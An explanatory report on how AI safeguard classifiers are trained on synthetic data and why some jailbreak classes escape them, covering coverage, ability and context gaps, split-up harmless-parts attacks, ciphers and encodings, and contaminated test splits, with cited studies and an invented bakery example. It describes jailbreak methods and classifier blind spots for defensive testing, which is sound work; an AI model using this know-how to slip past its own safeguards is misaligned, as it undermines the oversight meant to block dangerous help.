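# Attack classes that escape classifiers trained on synthetic data

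## How safeguard classifiers are trained on synthetic data

A safeguard classifier scores the inputs and outputs of an AI model, called the guarded model, as harmful or harmless, so that the company running the model can block the harmful ones. The classifier is usually a separate language model, but sometimes it is a small classifier that takes as input the guarded model's internal states, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. Companies use these classifiers in areas where a good answer could help someone do great damage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more recently cyberattacks. Many of the classifiers are trained largely on synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a model rather than collected from real users.

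Safeguard classifiers exist to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are crude, such as the very long prompts and erratic capital letters mentioned in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers. A jailbreak that works on only one question does limited harm. A universal jailbreak is more worrying because the same prompting strategy gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. The research paper behind the summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), explains that a novice attempting a long scientific process needs specific help at many steps and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so only a method that works question after question is much use. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment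 Safeguards Report* (2025), the novice would need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### Why refusal training was not enough

The first safeguard was refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model itself (trains it further on selected examples) to decline dangerous requests. This is much less effective against people who deliberately try to get around it. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers on about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the model blocked 14% of them.

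Sharma and colleagues built the prompts from known strong attacks and kept only those that drew harmful content from a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to help with any request. The 14% figure is therefore a rate against selected attacks and should not be read as the failure rate in ordinary use. But attackers also select their attacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that when it first committed to stronger safeguards, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them.

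Developers routinely respond to successful attacks by collecting them and training the model to refuse them. Sharma and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that the resistance did not generalize reliably. A model that had learned to resist an attack in ordinary text might still be vulnerable to it in code. They give this as one of their reasons for turning to classifiers.

A classifier has practical advantages. It has one narrow job, so a smaller and cheaper model can do it, and its makers can retrain it without touching the guarded model. It also allows a check at a different place. An input classifier reads the request alone, and an output classifier reads the answer alone. Sharma and colleagues used one of each. A dangerous answer stays dangerous however odd the prompt that drew it out, which is why the output classifier copes with many well-known jailbreaks. The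 input classifier is there partly to catch requests that try to get round the output classifier. (An exchange classifier reads the answer together with its request; Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later put one in place of the pair.)

The classifiers supplement refusal training. In its 2026 account of the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists the model's own safety training, access controls and offline monitoring as further layers. The layers fail in different ways, which is why there are several and why a tester has to distinguish between them.

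### From written rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content from which a model generates training examples. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but not recipes for mustard gas. The forbidden list for the chemical-weapons classifier included acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals.

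The permitted list was longer. It included harmless chemistry, such as cooking, soap and school experiments, and harmless topics unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. It also included harmful topics that don't involve chemistry, such as phishing scams, because this classifier was meant to catch only chemical weapons content. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples from the permitted rules to the training data raised the classifier's robustness to attacks by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry gives it high scores. Its developers must then raise the score needed to block a message so that ordinary users aren't blocked, which lets more attacks through.

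Next, a helpful-only model writes queries that span the constitution's categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Sharma and colleagues use a helpful-only model because an ordinary one would refuse much of the work. Some refusals still occur, so a second, prompted model finds and removes them. If polite refusals stayed in the data labeled "harmful", the classifier would learn that they are harmful. The researchers list filtering out refusals and off-topic answers among the details that implementers easily miss.

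Developers then create more training examples through augmentation, which means rewriting existing ones (by translating, paraphrasing or encoding them) without changing their meaning or label. This varies the form of the examples but not their subject matter, which the constitution determines. Sharma and colleagues translated examples between languages, had a model paraphrase them, varied the standing instructions that precede a conversation, applied known jailbreaking techniques, and combined these changes.

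Automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another, provides further training examples. The researchers gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it for new attacks. For long, many-message attacks, it first wrote an outline and then filled in each stage. Many of the generated attacks got past the target's defences without getting an answer to the forbidden question, and training on those made the classifier worse. Training on everything that counted as a success made it block too much. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what a helpful-only model would have said, and balanced them with a nearly equal number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects. Together these made up less than 2% of the training samples. The prototype classifiers used both, but the later chemical-weapons version left both out because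 the supposedly innocent questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the boundary between harmless and forbidden less clear.

Finally, the training set needs plain harmless text to reduce false alarms on ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly all of a deployed classifier's input. Sharma and colleagues added a pool of harmless requests and answers from outside contractors and used no real users' conversations for it.

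The team then fine-tuned language models on the data to act as classifiers. For the later version, they started from a model that had only been pretrained on raw text. Starting from a model already trained as an assistant gave worse results, probably because general safety training had taught it a different definition of harm from the constitution's. For example, it might treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution made finer distinctions.

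### A worked example

Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant and wants to keep its ginger biscuit recipe secret. The assistant's constitution forbids giving the recipe's quantities or method and permits all other talk about baking. The recipe stands in for the weapons information that a real system would protect.

| Step | Forbidden side | Permitted side |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Quantities or method for the house ginger biscuit | Other baking, including other ginger recipes |
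| Query the model writes | How much ginger goes into your house biscuit? | How much ginger goes into ordinary gingerbread? |
| Answer the model writes | Three teaspoons for every 200 grams of flour. | Many recipes use about two teaspoons for 350 grams of flour. |
| Label | Harmful | Harmless |
| Query after translation | Combien de gingembre mettez-vous dans votre biscuit maison ? | Combien de gingembre met-on dans un pain d'épices ordinaire ? |
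| Label after translation | Harmful | Harmless |

If the generating model had refused to share the recipe, the refusal filter would have dropped that answer. The house-biscuit query would also get a harmless answer, perhaps that the biscuit is crisp and contains wheat. Because the subject alone no longer separates the labels, the output classifier has to learn from the answer's content.

The bakery translated both forbidden and allowed examples for a similar reason. If it had translated only the forbidden ones, the classifier would have learned that French is harmful, because that would have been the easiest pattern in the data. Sharma and colleagues' prototype was also trained on augmented examples of both kinds.

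### Scoring an answer while it streams

Chat systems show an answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An output classifier that waited for the full answer would either act after the user had already seen the text or make every user wait for the answer to finish. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier therefore estimates, after each token, the probability that the whole answer, including the part not yet written, will be harmful. If this probability crosses a threshold, the system stops the stream.

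Training examples carry one label for the whole answer, so the developers ask the classifier to predict that label from every opening stretch of the text. For an answer of *T* tokens, with *y* = 1 if the whole answer is harmful and *y* = 0 if it is not, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

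The sum runs over every prefix of the answer, from the first token alone to the full text. At each prefix, the classifier outputs a probability *p* that the full answer is harmful. The binary cross-entropy term, BCE, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. For a harmful answer, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The first term, NTP, is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It helps preserve the classifier's skills as a language model, and the constant λ sets its weight.

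Sharma and colleagues also adjusted training to match how the classifier is used. A system that has stopped an answer cannot reverse the decision, so the highest score so far determines the outcome. Training on this running maximum sends a learning signal through only one token at a time, which can make training unstable. They therefore began with the score at each token and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

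In the bakery example, two answers might both open with a remark about creaming butter and sugar, but one goes on to give the secret quantities and is labelled harmful, while the other gives a general tip and is labelled harmless. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an ordinary cross-entropy loss pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, though nothing in it is harmful. Their own classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum over the guarded model's internal states. They trained it with a loss that weights each token in proportion to how strongly the probe already scores it as harmful. The innocent opening of a harmful answer then gets almost no weight, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a lot. They also averaged the scores over a short run of tokens, so that one high-scoring token could not get a whole answer flagged.

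When an output classifier stops an answer partway through, the user may already have seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues checked about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, cutting each blocked answer at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful.

### Choosing the thresholds

Developers must choose a threshold to turn a classifier's score into a decision. A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless traffic that the classifier flags. The first prototype of Sharma and colleagues was impractical to deploy because it favoured robustness so heavily that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

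For the later version, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak collection while the whole system's false-positive rate on harmless text stayed within fixed limits. On many-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, the rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model. It could be at most 5% on single-message WildChat requests, and could rise by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusal. On a sample of 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations, the resulting system's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model alone. Cunningham and colleagues later held most of the classifiers they compared to a stricter refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

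Averages like these don't show which users are affected most. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam for models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Sharma and colleagues attributed the difference to the classifier's limited grasp of advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally did better.

The threshold is also a policy choice. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, a band of mostly benign requests that the classifiers block on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company says it made this band wider than for earlier models. A wider band can catch attacks that score somewhat higher than ordinary traffic, but an attack that scores as low as an ordinary request, such as one for gardening advice, would get through unless the classifiers blocked those requests too.

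### Why developers make the data up

Real attacks with reliable labels are scarce. *Fence* (2026), which describes small guard models for particular applications, identifies the shortage of labelled adversarial samples as a weakness of the usual training sources.

The other reason is speed. If a new danger appears, the developers add a rule and run the pipeline again. Sharma and colleagues report that whenever they noticed a vulnerability during development, they could adapt their classifiers this way without collecting data by hand. The labelled data can also be reused. Cunningham and colleagues trained their successor classifiers on synthetic data made by the same method, and used part of it to train their probe.

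Other companies have built similar systems. The games platform Roblox trained its guard model on more than 384,000 examples, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). Some came from publicly available safety datasets, and the rest came from a pipeline in which a model responds to a scenario and a judge model labels the response against the platform's rules.

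In *SingGuard-NSFA*, Ant Group's SingGuard team (2026) went further and generated all of its training data. Its classifiers protect AI agents, which are models that run tools and take actions. Instead of a constitution, the team used a list of 185 risk variants. For each variant, 74 open models wrote pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless, that shared the same surface wording. Another model labelled the examples, and the team discarded any whose label didn't match the intended one. The team then used machine translation to spread the rest across 133 languages, had a stronger model relabel everything, and again discarded the mismatches. This left about 935,000 examples of requests and 274,000 of answers.

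### The weakness that comes with the method

A training set of this kind holds only the attack forms that its makers described or that their generator happened to produce.

The SingGuard list shows how the description given to the generators limits the data they produce. The team deliberately left out any risk that takes more than one message to detect. When it compared its list with a catalogue of 17 threats to AI agents from OWASP, a software-security organisation, the list covered 8. Using 74 generators and 133 languages doesn't help with the other nine, because no one asked the generators for examples of them.

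The generator narrows the training data further. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) identifies two basic constraints on training a guard model purely from synthetic data, the diversity of the examples and the faithfulness of their labels. A language model's outputs tend to cluster around the typical case, so if it is asked for a thousand questions about biscuits, many will be rewordings of the same question. *BARRED* splits the topic into dimensions, samples varied values along each, and has a panel of judge models debate every label. This covers the topic description more evenly, but it cannot add an attack form that is missing from both the description and the generator.

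The method's main selling point is a poor match for jailbreaks, because a constitution describes content and jailbreaks mostly change form. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which studies a guard model that its operators keep updating in production, observes that new techniques typically repackage familiar harmful intent in unfamiliar form. Editing the constitution is the right response when a new subject becomes dangerous. When a familiar subject is disguised in a new way, the constitution already covers it, and the developers instead need a new augmentation or a new description for the attack generator, which they can add only after someone has noticed the disguise. Sharma and colleagues did include one kind of form in their training. Their input classifier learns to block attempts to set up coded communication, or to disguise an answer so that no one can understand it without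 seeing the request.

Classifiers can generalise to forms of attack missing from their training data. The later system of Sharma and colleagues, for example, also stopped most attacks that used techniques absent from its augmentation. Researchers can measure this generalisation by keeping one kind of attack, called a held-out attack family, out of training entirely and testing the classifier on it afterwards. However, *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a small guard model trained on synthetic data, explicitly does not claim robustness to safety domains, tools or policies that its data did not cover.

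More data does not always help. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers improved substantially with larger training sets and generally improved with more kinds of augmentation. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found no gain from adding more. Adding examples therefore may not fix a particular miss in a particular classifier.

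### What counts as an escape

An escape occurs when the guarded model gives a user harmful help and the classifier fails to flag it. The definition requires both failures because either can occur without the other.

Say someone asks the bakery's assistant for the secret recipe in an unusual way. The attack escapes only if the assistant gives the recipe and no classifier flags it. If the assistant declines and the classifier raises no flag, nothing has escaped, although the input classifier may well have missed the request. If the assistant gives the recipe and the output classifier stops it, refusal training has failed, but the attack still hasn't escaped. A guarded model that refuses attacks reliably can therefore make a poor classifier look good, since those attacks never test whether the output classifier would have caught the answer. Faults elsewhere can also look like a classifier's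 mistake. In the prototype of Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error that retraining the classifier would not have fixed let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had already flagged the answer.

Attacks escape for different reasons, which the biscuit example can also illustrate. Suppose the bakery never trained its classifier on Welsh, and a question in Welsh gets through. If adding some Welsh examples to the training data fixes this, the miss was a coverage gap, meaning that the training data held too few examples of that kind. If the assistant is fluent in Welsh but the much smaller classifier cannot understand it, the miss is an ability gap, meaning that the guarded model can decode or understand something the classifier cannot.

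A context gap arises when the evidence lies outside the text the classifier is given. For example, an output classifier cannot identify "the yellow powder" in an answer as ginger if only the request explains what the powder is. In a harmless-parts case, the messages are harmful only in combination, as when a customer asks separate questions about flour, butter and oven temperature.

A structural blind spot is a miss that more training examples of the same kind cannot remove. Coverage gaps are by definition not structural. Ability gaps, context gaps and harmless-parts cases may be, but confirming this requires either adding such examples and finding that the misses remain, or showing that the classifier never receives the information it would need.

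## Testing why an attack class escapes

A log of escapes shows that the guarded model gave harmful help and that the classifier's score stayed low, but not why. A coverage gap, an ability gap, a context gap and a harmless-parts case all leave the same record, yet each needs a different repair. (This grouping is this report's own, not an established taxonomy.) To tell them apart, a tester has to change one thing at a time and see which change stops the misses.

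*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 still gave harmful answers after safety training. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a request can set these goals against each other. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model gains many abilities that safety training never touches. When a request relies on one of those abilities, the model can still understand and answer it, but its training to refuse doesn't carry over. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the same failure to safety training that uses relatively little data and overfits the patterns in it.

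Wei and colleagues were explaining the guarded model's own refusals, and their account changes when applied to a separate classifier. Competing objectives mostly stop being a cause, because nobody trains the classifier to be helpful to the user. Mismatched generalization now covers two possible problems. A model that answers a strange request has evidently understood it, so it lacked safety training on requests of that kind, which is a coverage gap. A separate classifier may have the same gap, but it may also be too weak to understand the request at all, which is an ability gap. Wei and colleagues anticipated the ability gap when they called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, they warned, attacks would use abilities of the model that a simpler mechanism cannot detect. They also argued that larger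 models would not solve the problem and might widen the mismatch, unless safety training grew to match.

This account does not cover context gaps or harmless-parts cases, which depend on how much text the classifier receives and how an attacker divides up a task.

### Four causes and their tests

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless-parts case | A careful person judges the message alone, then again with the rest of the conversation | The person finds that message harmless both times |
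| Context gap | Show the classifier more of the conversation | The misses disappear |
| Ability gap | Give the same text and the same training data to a stronger classifier | The stronger classifier catches the attacks |
| Coverage gap | Add examples of the class, then retest on fresh ones and on a held-out attack family | The same classifier now catches the attacks |

The table starts with human judgment, the test that takes the least effort. It takes an afternoon and can save a round of retraining. If a careful person who knows the policy sees nothing wrong with a message, labelling it "harmful" and adding it to the training data will mainly teach the classifier to flag ordinary messages.

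The person has to judge twice because the first verdict is ambiguous. In the bakery's "yellow powder" answer, a person sees nothing wrong until they read the request and learn that the powder is ginger, so this is a context gap. An answer about oven temperature stays harmless even after the person has read everything else, and only the collection of answers reveals the recipe.

The judging should be blind. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence built into the guarded model, used a blind check to test the automated judge that scored its experiments. An annotator labelled 540 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model, defence or test set each answer came from, and agreed with the judge on 525. When an annotator judges a classifier's misses, the tester should also mix in messages from ordinary traffic, so that the annotator doesn't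 assume every message is an attack.

A tester can show the classifier more text by adding the request to the answer, as an exchange classifier does, or by adding earlier messages. The classifier may need some retraining to use the longer format. Because a longer input can change the score by itself, the tester also needs a control that adds text from an unrelated conversation. If the catch rate rises just as much with the unrelated text, missing context was not why the attack escaped.

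The test for an ability gap is harder to interpret because a stronger classifier understands more but may also learn more from the same examples, so it can close a coverage gap too. One way to tell the two gaps apart is to ask the classifier's underlying model to restate the missed messages in plain words. If it can't, more labels are unlikely to help much. If it restates them correctly and the classifier still scores them low, the training data is more likely the cause.

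For a coverage gap, the tester adds examples of the missed class and retrains the classifier. Rapid response, in which developers patch a classifier soon after a new attack appears, depends on most misses being coverage gaps. The tester then retests on new attacks from the same class, to check whether the repair worked, and on a held-out attack family, to check whether the classifier learned anything broader. The retest should also hold the false-positive rate fixed, because retraining can raise every score and catch more attacks by flagging more of everything.

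### A test on forms absent from training

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on held-out attacks. They wrote attacks on ten forbidden questions by combining jailbreaking techniques from published work and their own red teaming with changes to the text, such as translation and rewording. Some of those changes also appeared in the training augmentation, so they set apart 5,681 attempts that used only techniques and changes absent from that augmentation. These included new jailbreaks and some aimed at systems with classifiers. The researchers report that the guarded system blocked 95% of the held-out attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. No single change to the text got answers to all ten questions.

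This is good evidence that a classifier trained on synthetic data can catch forms of attack that were not in its training data, but it is evidence about form only, because the ten questions stayed the same throughout. The researchers had also used their jailbreak collection to choose the thresholds, so the attacks were not entirely held out from development. That probably matters little, because two thresholds cannot store much information about thousands of prompts.

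The average also doesn't show how misses are distributed across techniques. A 5% miss rate on 5,681 attempts would be about 284 misses, which could be scattered across many techniques or concentrated in one that nearly always works. These are very different situations for a tester. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests that reveal when a new version has become vulnerable to one type of jailbreak while looking better overall.

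They also varied classifier size, the amount of training data and the kinds of augmentation, and compared catch rates at a fixed false-positive rate. In one experiment, they trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data with the same settings. Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks, and for input classification the gap in catch rate between familiar and held-out attacks shrank as size increased. The improvements described earlier, from more data and more kinds of augmentation, came from separate experiments.

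The gains from data and augmentation suggest that many of the original misses were coverage gaps. The gains from size fit an ability gap, though they could also come from better learning. But these curves are again averages over all the attacks and can rise while one family still escapes every time, so they don't replace a retest on that family.

Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for this, neither of which is that the classifiers are good at handling unfamiliar attacks.

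The held-out set changed the form of the requests, but an output classifier does not receive the requests. If someone asks for the ginger biscuit recipe in a form the bakery has never seen and the assistant replies in ordinary prose, the request is new to the input classifier, but the output classifier has trained on many similar answers.

The other reason is that the held-out set seemed to contain more jailbreaks that damaged the guarded model's ability to write a sensible answer. The researchers suspect that these poorer answers looked more suspicious and were therefore easier to catch. They are presumably also less useful to an attacker, so catching them matters less. A more capable guarded model might still answer coherently under the same attack, and the classifier would then lose this advantage. A proper test of an output classifier would hold out forms of answer rather than forms of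 request.

### New sources and altered text

An attack can be new to a classifier because it comes from an unfamiliar source or because someone has altered the text. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested these separately, using nine public collections that held 43,523 prompts after duplicates were removed. In the first test, they mixed the collections and split them at random into training and test sets. In the second, they trained on four collections and tested on the other five. In the third, they garbled the spelling of the prompts from the first test.

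The classifiers ranged from simple models that use word statistics and run on CPUs to fine-tuned language models. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks flagged). The last row is derived from the number of attacks in each test set.

| Classifier | Random split | New collections | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
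| LightGBM, using word statistics | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Gemma-2B, a fine-tuned language model | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M, a smaller language model | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Flagging every prompt | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 |

The scores in the middle column can mislead because that test set contains 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would outscore every classifier in the table. PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier from Meta, scored 0.984 while flagging all 100 harmless prompts. Mamba scored 0.981, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40 of them. Recall is more informative here. LightGBM caught 26% of the attacks from new collections, and Gemma caught 66.5%.

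LightGBM was also confident when it missed attacks. When Majhi and colleagues put it in a pipeline that passes doubtful prompts to a stronger model, 72% of the attacks from new collections never reached that model because LightGBM had rated them clearly benign. The researchers explain that word statistics give almost no weight to vocabulary missing from the training data. A tester who reviews only borderline cases won't find this kind of coverage gap.

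On garbled text the ranking reversed. LightGBM's score barely dropped, while Gemma's fell slightly below what a classifier would get by flagging everything. The comparison may not be quite even, because Majhi and colleagues describe this as a test of classifiers trained on plain text but list a separate decision threshold for LightGBM on the garbled set, and Mamba's training included garbled examples. Still, the result points to a risk in the ability test. The "stronger" model has to be better at reading the particular kind of text that escapes, and a larger model isn't automatically better at that.

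The study's pipeline processes each prompt independently, so it should miss an attack spread over several harmless messages. Yet in a trial on 500 five-message conversations that escalated gradually, LightGBM flagged every conversation, and 96% of them by the second message. Majhi and colleagues note that the escalation followed a template. Either the early messages already looked harmful or LightGBM had learned to recognize the template, so the trial provides little evidence about attacks whose parts really are harmless.

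Obidov and colleagues got a much more encouraging result from far less data. Their method leaves the guarded model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken some of its attention heads (components that carry information between words) as the model processes a prompt. They trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. When the harmful examples were all plain requests with no jailbreak, the defended models still rejected 96.44% of attacks, averaged over nine attack types and five models. Drawing the 15 harmful examples from three attack families instead raised the average only to 96.58%.

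This result probably differs from LightGBM's collapse on new collections because the two guards have different starting points. LightGBM uses only the vocabulary in its training data, while AttentionSwitch works inside a language model that can already interpret requests and refuse them. Without any added defence, the five models rejected between 43% and 87% of the attacks, or 71% on average. The plain examples probably strengthened this existing tendency to refuse. An ability gap also cannot arise in the usual way, because the guard and the guarded model are the same network.

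The nine attack types also cover a narrow range. Six use strings of text that a computer has optimised against a model, and one consists of undisguised harmful requests. None uses ciphers, little-used languages or tasks split into parts. The weakest result with plain training examples was 84.68%, for one model against an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. When the researchers let attacks adapt to the defence, average rejection fell to 85.23%.

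So a classifier doesn't always need training examples of every disguise. It may be enough that the disguised request and the plain one already look alike in the internal states the classifier uses. This has to be measured for each attack class, and results on optimised strings don't show whether it holds for a cipher.

### When the test set resembles the training set

All of these tests depend on how the tester divides attacks between training and testing. Synthetic attacks come in batches, with many questions in one template and several rewordings of each. If the split is random, near-copies of the same attack end up in both sets, and the classifier can do well on the test by recognising the template.

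Even a few variants per template are enough to give nearly every test prompt a close variant in the training set. Suppose each template produces five variants and every prompt has an 80% chance of going into the training set. The chance that none of a test prompt's four other variants is in the training set is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't help much. Majhi and colleagues compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from a text, and confirmed that no prompt appeared on both sides of their random split. But changing one character changes the hash, so a reworded copy passes the check. When they trained Gemma on the mixed data from all nine collections instead of four, its score on the five test collections rose from 0.795 to 0.997. The rise could come from closing a coverage gap or from memorization, because the mixed data included material from those same five collections,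 probably with many of the same prompts. Mamba's high score on new collections may have a similar problem, because a single trained version was used for all three tests. The score is comparable with the others only if Mamba's training also left out the five test collections.

Even without near-copies, a classifier can infer the label from cues shared by prompts from the same source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on the internal states of language models, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where each dataset contributes to both training and testing, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore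 rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

This happened because the probes had partly learned to recognise datasets. Another classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so in those datasets the source determined the label. Fomin also found substantial gaps in mixed datasets, and standard corrections such as reweighting the examples did not close them. A classifier trained on synthetic data could learn the same shortcut if one model wrote all the harmful examples and the harmless ones came from somewhere else.

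Tests on newly written attacks show even larger drops, though these tests often change other things too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The study suggests overfitting and possibly contamination, where test prompts leak into the training data. But the new prompts also hid their intent behind a professional context, so they were probably harder for any classifier.

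*GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a widely used detector scored an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps public data and 0.000 on an unseen one. It treats this as a failure to generalise. But the detector's makers had trained it to spot prompt injection, and the unseen benchmark consists of requests for harmful content and harmless counterparts, so some of the drop may be due to the change of task.

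*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a small guard model, reports overlap better. After finding contamination in one attack category of a test set, the developers removed the whole category and scored the model again. Recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784. They note that the removal also changed the mix of attacks, and that a recall of 0.999 on another set, which the model had partly seen, is not an independent estimate of generalisation.

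The remedy is to split the data by group, so that all variants of one template or original question are in either the training set or the test set, not both. At least some of the test attacks also come from a generator or writer who contributed nothing to the training set.

### A worked retest

Suppose the bakery's output classifier misses two classes of answer. In one, the assistant gives the secret recipe in rhyme. In the other, it calls ginger "the yellow powder" because the user asked it to.

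The bakery adds 1,000 harmful examples of each class to the training data, along with an equal number of harmless look-alikes. The look-alikes are rhymes about other biscuits and recipes in which the yellow powder is custard powder. Each retest uses 200 new harmful answers per class from a writer who did not work on the training data. For each retest, the bakery sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless look-alikes. All the numbers are invented.

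| Classifier (invented results) | Rhymed recipes caught | "Yellow powder" recipes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Retrained with new examples | 184 of 200 (92%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Stronger model, same examples, answer alone | Not run | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| Retrained to read the request as well | Not run | 178 of 200 (89%) |

The rhymed recipes were a coverage gap, since new examples removed most of the misses. But the classifier may have learned only about rhyme, and nothing about disguise in general. Suppose the bakery also kept recipes told as bedtime stories out of training, and the classifier's catch rate on those rose from 34% to 38% after it trained on the rhymed examples. With 200 answers in each test, the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the change.

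Retraining barely changed how many of the "yellow powder" recipes the classifier caught, and the stronger model did no better, because the wording doesn't show whether a recipe is a leak. "Add three teaspoons of the yellow powder" is a leak if the powder is ginger and harmless if it is custard powder. A classifier that reads only the answer must give both the same score, so on answers like these it can't catch a larger share of leaks than the share of harmless recipes it flags. The 40 leaks it caught presumably contained other clues. If the bakery had left out the custard recipes, the retrained classifier could have seemed to work very well by flagging every mention of yellow powder.

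When the classifier receives the request as well as the answer, it catches 89%. The misses were therefore due to missing context, and they reflect a structural limitation only for a classifier that receives the answer alone.

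## Ciphers and encodings

An encoding rewrites text by a fixed public rule, as Morse code does. A cipher's rule also depends on a key, such as how many places each letter moves along the alphabet. If every letter moves one place, "three teaspoons" becomes "uisff ufbtqppot". Models learn many encodings and ciphers in pretraining, and may answer a coded request that they would have refused in plain English. This is an example of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described. Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* that this weakness depends on a model's ability. Of the other models they compared with GPT-4, only Claude 2 could converse in ASCII codes (the numbers computers use for letters), and none could converse in a shifted alphabet.

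A classifier guarding a model that can read coded requests has to recognise them too, and the reason it fails depends on the code. Standard encodings are public, so any capable model can decode them. A user can also invent a code and explain it to the model during the conversation. Some text is so hard to decode that it takes a model with more ability or computing time than the classifier has.

### Standard encodings

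Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two small open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then in 19 altered forms. In plain text, the classifiers blocked 98 and 99 of the harmful requests. In the 12 altered forms that were standard codes, neither classifier blocked more than 2 requests out of 100.

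These classifiers can only output a verdict, so Zhang and colleagues asked the general-purpose models behind them to decode the messages. The model behind Llama Guard decoded no messages in 12 of the 19 forms, and the one behind WildGuard decoded none in 14. This suggests that the classifiers lack the ability to read many of the codes, in which case more labelled examples would teach them little except that coded text looks suspicious.

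The researchers also trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless plain text using a classifier's internal states, then applied it to the coded text. On Llama Guard, the probe flagged 77 of 100 harmful requests in a shifted alphabet, none of which the classifier blocked, but the probe was probably responding to surface features. The model behind Llama Guard could not decode that alphabet at all, and the probe scored barely higher on it than on other codes the model could not decode. Length is one such surface feature, since the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and coding a text doesn't hide which is longer. Under an ordinary significance test, the probe's results were significant for 17 of the 19 forms on one classifier and 12 on the other. After stricter controls, 3 and 4 remained, and none of those was a standard code. Zhang and colleagues therefore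 call the standard codes "unmeasured" and do not claim that the classifiers failed to decode them. The failed restatements are better evidence of an ability gap than the probe results.

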